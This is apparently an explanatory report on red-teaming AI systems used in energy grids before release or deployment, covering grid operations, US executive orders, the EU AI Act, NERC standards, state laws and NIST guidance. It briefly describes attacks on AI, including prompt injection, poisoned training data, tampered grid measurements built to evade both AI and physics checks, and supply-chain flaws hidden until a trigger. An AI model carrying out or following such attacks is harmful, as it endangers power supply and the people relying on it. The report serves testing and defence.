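# Red-team testing of AI systems in energy infrastructure before release

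## AI in energy systems and what red-teaming means

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. The practice began in the military, then spread to computer security and later to artificial intelligence, where testers try to make a system behave dangerously or make mistakes before someone else does. It matters for energy because electricity companies now rely on AI for part of their work, and a few use it in the control room, where a bad instruction can cause a blackout.

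In October 2023 the White House announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, would set rigorous standards for red-teaming AI before public release. The government would then apply them to critical infrastructure, including energy. The announcement accompanied Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

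### How operators run a grid

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match consumption second by second. When the two differ, the frequency of the alternating current departs from its set value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). If it departs far enough, automatic systems disconnect generators and whole districts to protect equipment. Voltage also has to stay within limits, and a line that carries too much current overheats.

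Sensors send voltages, power flows and switch positions to a control room every few seconds. Staff there forecast demand, schedule power plants to meet it and then dispatch them, telling each plant how much to produce. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, calls the control room operator the brain of the grid. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes utility control rooms where operators use several separate platforms and must start, set up and interpret each platform's analytical modules by hand.

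Operators also have to know what would happen if something broke. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes this work at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage network. An analyst starts from a concrete question, such as the effect of taking a line out of service, then gathers data, makes assumptions, runs a simulation and repeats the process with new scenarios. The standard check, called "N-1" analysis, removes one line or generator from the simulated network and tests whether everything left stays within its limits.

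Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. NIST's definition covers programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Unlike a fault in an office computer, which loses data, a fault in OT can open a breaker or make a turbine spin too fast. Gas pipelines also depend on OT, which controls their valves and compressors.

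Engineers picture OT in layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight domestic and foreign partner bodies, uses a common version. Sensors and actuators are at the bottom, followed by local controllers, the supervisory systems that operators watch (known as SCADA), site-wide systems, and the company's business network at the top. The layer matters for testing because people have less time to catch an AI system's mistake the closer the system is to the equipment.

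### Four kinds of AI system

Forecasting and fault-detection models are the oldest and most common kind of AI in energy systems. They learn from past data to predict tomorrow's demand or to spot a transformer that is about to fail. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, according to *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection from the trade publication Utility Dive. These models don't control equipment directly, but they can do harm when people and programs rely on their output. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for an IEEE task force, points out that a corrupted forecast leads to the wrong generation schedule and too little reserve.

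Automatic controllers act on equipment without waiting for a person. Most contain no machine learning and follow fixed logic written by an engineer. But CISA reports that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models, which help balance loads, flag odd readings or hold equipment in a known safe state. CISA doesn't name any plants that use them, and it advises companies to limit AI's active control of operational technology unless a human is in the loop.

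An operator agent uses a large language model (a model that takes and produces ordinary text) to recommend or take actions in running a plant or grid. In 2024, NREL, a US national laboratory, described what it called the first research effort to apply generative AI in a grid control room. The model would analyse procedures, simulate scenarios and suggest actions, and the operator would decide. California ISO, which runs most of California's high-voltage grid, describes a pilot in its *2025 Year in Review* in which a language model helps staff handle requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. By 2026 the vendor, OATI, reported in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a version with several cooperating agents was in production there, with the human operator keeping final authority. This is the vendor's account of its own product, though its customer was on the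 same panel.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) traces this shift across the research literature, but the shift is in tension with official advice. CISA places language models mainly in the business network, well away from the equipment, and says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. An agent that handles maintenance requests makes no safety decisions itself, but it affects what information reaches the person who does.

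The last kind is general-purpose models that outsiders could misuse, such as the models behind ChatGPT. This risk exists even if no energy company has bought an AI system. California ISO cites ChatGPT to explain the sort of model its pilot uses, and anyone with an account can use ChatGPT. Executive Order 14110 called the most capable of these models "dual-use foundation models". Its definition includes models that could enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, even if the developer has added safeguards against such use.

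### Public release and deployment

Public release happens when a developer makes a model available to customers or the public, and deployment happens when an energy company puts an AI system to work in its own operations. Considerable engineering can take place between the two. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that OATI held months of meetings with more than 200 staff at California's grid operator. OATI's engineers then set out to train the product's underlying models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. A general-purpose model tested before release has not yet had this kind of customization.

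Connecting a language model to tools can create new ways for it to fail. The RTE researchers gave language-model agents access to their grid simulator through 34 tools, 16 of which inspect, change or manage elements of the network model. The agents work only in simulation, and the researchers list several problems to solve before operational use. Picault and Goubet want access to depend on the user's role, so that staff who operate the grid cannot use tools meant for planners who redesign it. A red team could try to persuade the agent to break that rule, but only after someone has written the rule and connected the tools.

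A test before deployment also does not make up for a missing test before release. A utility that tests its own maintenance assistant does not learn how someone else could use the underlying model to attack another utility. It also usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If many companies build on the same model, they all inherit its flaws, which is a strong practical reason to look for those flaws once, before the model is released.

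CISA recommends that companies deploying AI test it in stages. They begin on dedicated test equipment, where crude simulations allow quick repetition, then move on to more realistic systems that include real hardware. The AI should enter live operation only after sufficient testing on those systems, and then for further tests. Test facilities, whether simulated or physical, are called testbeds, and they let people attack a system without risk to live supply.

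Red-teaming assumes that a company can tell what its AI did. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it then did, or why. Without that record, a red team can provoke a failure and show that it happened, but will struggle to identify what to fix.

### What counts as red-teaming

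Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. The testers often work alongside the system's developers, in a controlled setting. Dedicated teams most often carry out the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse.

CISA's 2024 definition is narrower. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". If a developer's own staff spend a month attacking a model before release, that is red-teaming under the executive order but not under CISA's definition, because no third party took part. CISA's definition is looser in another respect, since it does not mention adversaries. An outside laboratory could meet it by running a routine safety check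 without trying to break anything. A reader therefore can't tell from the term alone how hard the testers tried to break a system or whether they came from outside the developer, and whether they must come from outside is still disputed.

Spring and Bawa also treat red-teaming as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and argue that AI needs no separate tradition of testing. They write that ordinary software has always had safety risks and can be unpredictable too. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software had a timing flaw that led to several deaths in the 1980s. This is a good argument for borrowing the discipline of software testing, but a weaker one for thinking that existing tests suffice in a power plant. Guidance that CISA itself led a year later warns that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may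 fall short of the safety standards OT requires.

Benchmarks are the related test most easily confused with red-teaming. A benchmark scores a system's average performance on a fixed set of tasks. For a grid, that average can mislead. Zografopoulos and colleagues note that a model forecasting electricity prices may slightly improve its average error and still miss price spikes, fail in extreme weather or give overconfident answers when its data are corrupt. A fixed set of attacks has a similar weakness, because defences that hold against known patterns may fail against an adaptive attacker, who changes approach after seeing how the system responds.

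A penetration test is an attempt to break into a network or a piece of software. Spring and Bawa list it, along with vulnerability scanning and configuration testing, as technical work that CISA supports after deployment. It overlaps with red-teaming when an attacker could get in through the AI system itself. But an operator agent can give dangerous advice even if nobody has broken into the network, and a penetration test that covers only the network's defences will miss that problem.

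Acceptance tests check whether a product does what the buyer ordered. In a hypothetical example from CISA, the buyer wants an AI system that detects generator failures 30 days ahead, reduces downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and does not push network use above 80% of capacity. A product could meet all these targets and still be easy to fool. A red team would try to make the model classify a failing generator as healthy, or a healthy one as failing. The guidance treats red-teaming as separate from acceptance testing and recommends repeating it at intervals while the system is in use.

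Commercial use of the term is looser. *AI ‘red-teaming’ for critical infrastructure industries*, published by DNV, a consultancy that sells red-teaming, sensibly distinguishes simulating attacks from checking compliance with set standards. But its example of checking that a maintenance model finds faults without false alarms or misses is an accuracy test, not red-teaming, unless someone is trying to cause those errors.

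Attacking AI in power systems also requires knowledge of power engineering. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that a standard technique for fooling image-recognition models works poorly against AI that looks for tampered grid measurements. The altered values no longer agree with the physics of the network, so a conventional check catches them first. Researchers have evaded both the AI and the conventional check with attacks designed specifically for the grid. A team that knew machine learning but not power engineering could try the standard technique, see it fail, and report that the system was safe.

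### The Energy Department's four categories of risk

The executive order also called for assessments of AI risk in each critical sector. The Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) summarized the energy assessment on April 29, 2024. The department sorted the risks into four broad categories (as Utility Dive reported), and each category calls for a different test.

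| Category of risk | Example in an energy system | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional failure of the AI | A demand forecast goes badly wrong in a storm unlike any in its training data | Simulation of rare and extreme conditions, with no attacker |
| Adversarial attack on the AI | Someone alters the measurements that a fault detector reads, or the data it learns from | Red-teaming of the whole system in a testbed, including its training data |
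| Hostile use of AI | Someone uses a public model to help plan an attack on a utility | Misuse tests by the developer or outside experts before public release |
| Compromise of the AI software supply chain | A component arrives with a hidden flaw that a supplier or intruder put there | Checks on the origin of components, and security tests of suppliers and update channels |

Red-teaming in the strict sense fits the two middle rows best, but different parties are responsible for each. An energy company can arrange attacks on its own fault detector, but it has no say over what a developer tests before releasing a public model, even though an attack aided by that model might hit the company's network. The last row is the hardest for any test of behaviour, because a hidden flaw may have no visible effect until the system receives a trigger that testers have no reason to try.

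The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments across all sectors in December 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that none fully covered the six activities it considers the basis of a sound risk assessment. GAO also found that none combined the size of a possible harm with its likelihood, and that a revised federal template issued that August still did not fully address likelihood. An energy company that could afford only one of these tests would get little help from the categories in choosing it.

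## What governments require before release or deployment

No US federal rule requires developers to red-team AI models before release or energy companies to red-team AI systems before deployment, although the October 2023 announcement suggested that both requirements were coming. The existing binding requirements come from the European Union, the body that enforces grid reliability in North America, and a few US states. Only one, an EU rule for the largest general-purpose models, explicitly mentions adversarial testing.

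### What the 2023 order required

The White House fact sheet accompanying Executive Order 14110, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said that the Department of Homeland Security would apply NIST's planned standards to critical infrastructure. It also said that developers of the most powerful models would have to share the results of all their red-team safety tests with the government.

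Unlike a fact sheet, an executive order has legal force, but mainly over federal agencies, because it is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It can bind private companies only through powers Congress has already granted. The order the White House issued that day was narrower than the fact sheet on almost every point.

The order's firmest duty fell on developers. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building dual-use foundation models. Until officials settled on a better threshold, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and their red-team results. Before NIST issued its guidance, the required results were those from any red-teaming the companies had already done on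 biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order did not require companies to run such tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report. The order also did not let the government block a release because of a bad result. The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under the act, a company that wilfully withholds required information risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the individuals responsible risk up to a year in prison.

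NIST had 270 days to establish guidelines that would "enable" developers to conduct red-teaming. The stated aim was to promote consensus industry standards, which companies adopt by agreement. NIST is not a regulator, so a developer could ignore the guidelines without penalty.

Homeland Security's task differed most from the promise. The order gave the department 180 days to work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. That framework, published in January 2023, nine months before the order, is a general method for managing risk, not a standard for red-teaming. The order also mentioned "other appropriate security guidance", which could include red-teaming, but it did not call for it.

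One clause of the order could have led to binding rules for energy companies. It required White House officials, within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, to coordinate work towards making all or part of them mandatory. But the order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves the mandatory reliability rules for the US grid. The president could only encourage FERC to consider acting.

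The Energy Department had 270 days to plan AI evaluation tools and testbeds and, as far as its budget allowed, to carry out the plan. The tools had to assess whether a model could produce outputs that threatened critical infrastructure or energy security, or that posed nuclear, chemical or biological hazards. Utilities did not have to test their own systems on these testbeds.

### What agencies delivered before January 2025

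A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) said that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule. Developers had reported their red-team results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring such reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule.

The US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within NIST, began testing major new models before release under agreements with two developers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies as Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave NIST access to the models before and after public release. They did not provide for publishing the results, and they did not cover the other leading developers.

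The list has less on energy. Homeland Security had issued its guidelines for infrastructure owners, and an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure had met three times. The Energy Department had assessed risks to the grid and expanded its testbeds. The only listed use of those testbeds is testing models' risk to nuclear security. The list is the administration's own account, and finishing on time is a weak measure of quality. The energy risk assessment counted as complete despite the gaps GAO later found.

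Homeland Security published its guidelines in April 2024, so the 240-day period for working towards a mandate ended in late December. On January 20, 2025, President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148, before any agency had made the guidelines binding on energy companies. NIST's documents stayed available, but the rescission removed the instruction behind the reporting duty.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

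President Trump signed the current order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a process for reviewing the most capable models. NIST, which was central to the 2023 plan, has only a consulting role under the new order, through the Secretary of Commerce.

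The agencies first develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly how good it is at hacking, and set a threshold. They may share the assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate. A utility has no right to see the tests, the threshold or a model's score.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

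Under the order, the developer may let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The order also provides for confidentiality and for protecting the developer's intellectual property.

The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service gives infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. A utility with early access could use the model to look for flaws in its own software and fix them before attackers had the same tool. The order also tells CISA to help local utilities access cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

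Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) describes the window as up to 30 days before release. The order counts that window back from the release to trusted partners and sets no minimum period between that release and the public one. A developer could therefore comply while giving utilities very little time to patch before the public, including attackers, gets the model.

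The order does not mention red-teaming. A benchmark of hacking ability helps show whether someone could use a model to attack a utility, but not how an operator agent built on that model would behave under attack. That agent may not exist when the government's 30 days begin.

Developers face no penalty for not participating. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the voluntary approach as a deliberate break with Biden's. The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become targets.

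### The unpublished framework

The order left the working rules to a voluntary framework due by August 1, 2026. On August 3, a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline. But Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported that the official gave no details. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments of what frontier models could do in an attack.

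Officials reviewed the framework with industry the next day. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it and would share the details only with participating companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies at the review. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies had joined, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

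Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by US companies. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. If testers find after release that such a model is useful for attacking power companies, the developer can't withdraw the copies already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for models a developer can switch off, so the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds.

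The secrecy around the White House's framework for testing AI models soon drew opposition. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies on September 3, along with criticism from the group Protect Democracy. On September 9, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president to publish the document. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on September 10 that the White House had not published it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who has access to it.

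There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because published hacking tasks could give attackers ideas and developers could train their models to do well or badly on them. The case is weaker for keeping secret the rules about which models qualify, how long the review takes and who gets early access. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the White House can publish the framework. Unless it does, a utility buying an AI product can't tell whether the underlying model should have gone through the review.

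The term "voluntary" also needs some qualification. On June 26, before the framework existed, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of a new model at the administration's request. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Anthropic announced hours later that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner's full title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) predicts that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's procedures.

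Government pressure falls on a handful of developers, one release at a time, and has not produced a public standard that a power company could hold a supplier to.

On September 29, 2026, the White House added another voluntary commitment, an accord signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. It says that developers of frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities, including cyber risks, during training and deployment. An internal team, and then an independent auditor or evaluator, should check that the controls work, and a board committee would oversee both. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The signatories left open whether the measures should become law. Bills before Congress would require evaluations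 before release.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union has binding rules for both public release and deployment, but the stronger testing duty applies to public release. Its AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including use as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example it gives is a system that monitors water pressure.

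An AI system that detects a dangerous pressure rise in a gas network and triggers a shutdown would very likely qualify. A model that forecasts tomorrow's demand probably would not, even though a bad forecast can leave a grid short of reserve. Operator agents are harder to classify. An agent that only drafts replies to maintenance requests has no obvious safety function, while one that warns staff about overloaded lines might have one. The preamble also excludes components whose sole purpose is cybersecurity.

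These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Energy equipment often stays in service for decades, so this exemption could last a long time.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has most of the duties. It must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life and, before the system enters use, test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. It must also make the system resilient to outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

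The act comes close to requiring a red team. It requires resilience to attack but lets the provider decide how to demonstrate it. A provider could attack its own system for months, or run a fixed set of known attacks and write up the results. Technical standards may narrow the choice, but following them is optional.

For energy systems, the provider assesses its own compliance under a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality system and technical documents, declares that the product complies and attaches the CE mark. No outside body has to test or approve the product. A regulator can investigate afterwards, and the maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

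An energy company that uses a high-risk system has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Wilden's expert described utilities that were unable to reconstruct what their AI did, and the logs could help with this problem.

The act's explicit testing duty applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", who must carry out and document adversarial testing. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The preamble's list of risks to consider includes offensive cyber capabilities and a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission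 has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026.

The act lets a developer meet this duty with its own staff or outside testers, and does not require it to connect the model to a simulated grid. A European utility therefore benefits from red-team testing of the general model, but the agent it builds from that model may never be tested this way.

### Reliability standards for the North American grid

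The rules that most directly bind US power companies predate the current generation of AI. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. These become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and many Canadian provinces adopt them too. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of the computers the grid depends on. The maximum US penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

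The standards apply to computers and other programmable devices according to how much harm their loss or misuse could do to the grid, and do not mention AI models as a separate class. If a company installs an AI system on a server inside a major control centre, the rules cover the server and its software. They may not cover a chatbot on the business network that has no control over grid equipment. The standards generally don't cover local distribution networks, and gas pipelines have a separate security regulator.

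The CIP-010 standard usually requires a company to carry out an active vulnerability assessment of a new device before connecting it to the systems of the highest-impact control centres. The company must also assess those systems at least every 36 months, in a test environment where feasible. Assessors look for weaknesses such as open network ports, poor access controls and known software flaws. The standard also governs configuration changes, which matters when a supplier updates an AI model.

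This security work is useful, but, as with a penetration test, nobody has to check whether an operator agent can be tricked into giving dangerous advice. CIP-013, the supply-chain standard, requires companies to plan for vendor risks and to address matters such as incident notices and software integrity in procurement, but it doesn't require them to test a trained model for hidden behaviour.

The power company can do all of this testing itself. Regional bodies working under NERC then audit its records to check whether the testing took place, but they do not necessarily repeat it. The company also remains responsible for operating the grid within its limits, whatever tools it relied on. It therefore has a strong financial reason to distrust advice from an untested AI system, although no rule requires it to red-team that system.

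### Montana and California

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, applies when a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The company that deploys the system must write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or another recognized standard. Under the act's wording, this duty begins after deployment. The act prescribes no test and sets no specific penalty for failing to write the policy.

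A company could satisfy the Montana law by writing a careful policy, without trying to break its AI system. A good policy may still help by committing the company to testing, which NIST's framework treats as part of managing risk. But the law only requires the company to consider that framework, and the system may already be running by the time the company writes the policy.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, regulates AI developers rather than energy companies. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The state attorney general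 can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 requires developers to carry out any adversarial tests they promise in their frameworks, but it does not prescribe red-teaming. The law's main contribution is disclosure. A utility can read the summary for a model it plans to use and see whether anyone outside the developer tested it. This is more information than the federal framework provides.

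The summary has to cover only catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A large blackout could reach either threshold. For cyberattacks, however, the definition refers to a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human attacker plan and run an attack on a power company may fall outside it. Many developers assess that risk anyway.

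Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 against state AI laws, which his administration calls inconsistent and costly. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so both laws stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is bound | Test demanded | Who tests | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Federal agencies; developers of the largest models through reporting | None; developers reported red-team results they had | Developer | Reporting was mandatory; rescinded January 20, 2025 |
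| Executive Order 14409 and its framework (2026) | Federal agencies; developers that opt in | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | Federal government; the NSA director designates models | Voluntary for developers |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Six signatory companies | Checks on internal controls | Internal team and outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk energy uses | Providers of safety components; lighter duties for users | Testing against preset measures; resilience to attack, with no red team specified | Provider | Binding from December 2, 2027; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
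| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers | Adversarial testing | Developer or outsiders | Binding since August 2, 2025; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Vulnerability assessments of computer systems | Power company, subject to audit | Binding; US penalties above $1.5 million per violation per day |
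| Montana Right to Compute Act | Companies deploying AI that controls critical infrastructure | None; a risk-management policy | No tester required | Binding; no specific penalty |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Risk assessments of the developer's own design | Developer, which must disclose any outside role | Binding; up to $1 million per violation |

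## How NIST approaches the testing

NIST writes guidance that companies may adopt, develops ways to measure what AI systems do, and supplies technical material to the bodies that write industry standards. It does not license AI systems or approve their release. Utilities use its work by choice, or because a contract or a law such as Montana's refers to it. Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, NIST has been replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, so some recent titles use "SI" instead of "AI".

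### The risk framework and its Measure function

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a utility wants an operator agent to handle maintenance requests. Under Govern, the utility decides who is responsible for the agent and who may switch it off. Under Map, staff write down what the agent is for and how it could do harm, for example by recommending two outages that together leave a town supplied by a single power line. Under Measure, they test for those harms. Under Manage, they use the results to decide whether to install the agent at all, what to fix first and what to do when it fails.

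Adversarial testing fits mainly into two parts of Measure. Under Measure 2.6, which covers safety, the company should evaluate the system regularly and show that the remaining risk is within its chosen tolerance and that the system can fail safely in conditions beyond its knowledge. Under Measure 2.7, the company should evaluate and document the system's security and resilience. A red team is an obvious way to do both evaluations, but a company could follow 2.7 with a vulnerability scan and a written report.

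Measure 1.3 of the framework calls for testing by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, so an expert from another team in the same organization could do it. NIST leaves each organization to set its own risk tolerance, so two utilities could get the same result from the same agent and reach opposite decisions, both in line with the framework.

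Some testers want more detail. *CLS Labs Contributes to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Arbour, 2026) describes suggested actions that the security firm CLS submitted for Measure 2.6 and 2.7, among other parts. The firm based them on more than 1.5 million adversarial probes of over 270 models. It has a commercial interest in this kind of testing, but Measure 2.6 and 2.7 don't specify how many attacks a utility should try.

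On the website for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency describes version 1.0 as under revision and gives no date for a replacement.

### Guidance and tools for developers

The 2023 order required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming. In its account of progress on this and related tasks, NIST lists a draft guide to misuse risk, test software called Dioptra, and ARIA, a programme for testing AI in conditions closer to real use. None of these is a general standard for red-teaming.

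NIST's most detailed finished guidance is its generative AI profile, AI 600-1, released on July 26, 2024. It applies the risk framework to models that produce text, images or code, and lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. One action is to red-team the system against attacks such as prompt injection (text that makes a model ignore its instructions) and poisoned training data, and against use of the model to attack other systems. Pillsbury's *AI Testing*, a law firm's guide, includes information security and flaws in suppliers' components among the risks most relevant to a business customer, and both matter for a utility that builds an agent on another company's model.

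According to an appendix to AI 600-1, a red team can consist of members of the public, specialists, both, or people working with an AI system, and the quality of the results depends on the team's expertise. For a grid, that is a reason to include power engineers. NIST also warns in the profile that tests before deployment may not match the conditions of actual use. The profile does not specify how long a team should work or how many failures are too many.

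AI 800-1 covers the risk that someone will misuse a powerful general-purpose model. Its first draft set seven objectives for developers: anticipating how people might misuse a model, planning for that risk, protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk, making sure it has been managed before release, responding to misuse afterwards and disclosing suitable information about it. Red-teaming is part of measuring the risk, and testers try to get past a model's safeguards as a determined attacker would. A developer following this guidance would look for ways its model could help someone attack a power company, even if the developer had no energy customers.

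NIST issued the second draft of AI 800-1 on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump rescinded the executive order that had prompted it. NIST added two appendices that apply the guidelines to specific dangers, one of them cyberattacks. The document seems to have remained a draft, since the centre's NIST news list from December 2026 does not include a final version.

The adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2, gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks. NIST published the current final edition in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack takes place, such as training or use, which together make up a threat model. A supplier's claim that its fault detector "resists attack" means little without these details, so a utility could ask how the detector performs when an attacker can change some of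 its measurements but cannot see its internal workings.

On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102e2026, which focuses on attacks on AI agents and includes a separate index of them. This is a useful change for energy companies because attackers can exploit both the documents an agent reads and the tools it calls. Comments on the draft close on December 18. The taxonomy defines attacks and describes defences, but it does not specify which attacks a developer should run.

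Dioptra is free, open-source software that helps testers run attacks on a model and measure how much they degrade its performance. It covers certain kinds of attack. A utility could measure a fault detector's accuracy on clean data, then measure it again under attack, with and without a defence. Another team can try to reproduce the results. But accuracy describes only the model, and the utility also needs to know how an attack would affect the grid.

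Pillsbury warns that a customer's contract may forbid running test software against a supplier's AI service, and that heavy testing could disrupt the service for others. A utility should therefore secure the right to test before it signs. In workshop slides from January, NIST (2026) still listed Dioptra among its current work on AI security.

### The planned profile for critical infrastructure

NIST has begun one document specifically for operators of critical infrastructure, a "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure" profile that will adapt the risk framework to their needs. It published a short concept note for the profile on April 7, 2026. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy among the sectors the profile will cover.

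In their note in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation as stringent requirements in these sectors. They also stress adversarial robustness and rigorous test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They do not define these terms or give numbers for them, but most have settled meanings in engineering, and each would call for a different test.

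**Deterministic behaviour** means that the same input always produces the same output. A protective relay with fixed settings should trip at the same current every time. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may give two different answers about the same overloaded line. Developers can remove much of this randomness, or let the model only propose actions that a fixed program then checks. Determinism helps a red team because the team can repeat any failure it finds, but a deterministic controller can still make the same dangerous mistake every time.

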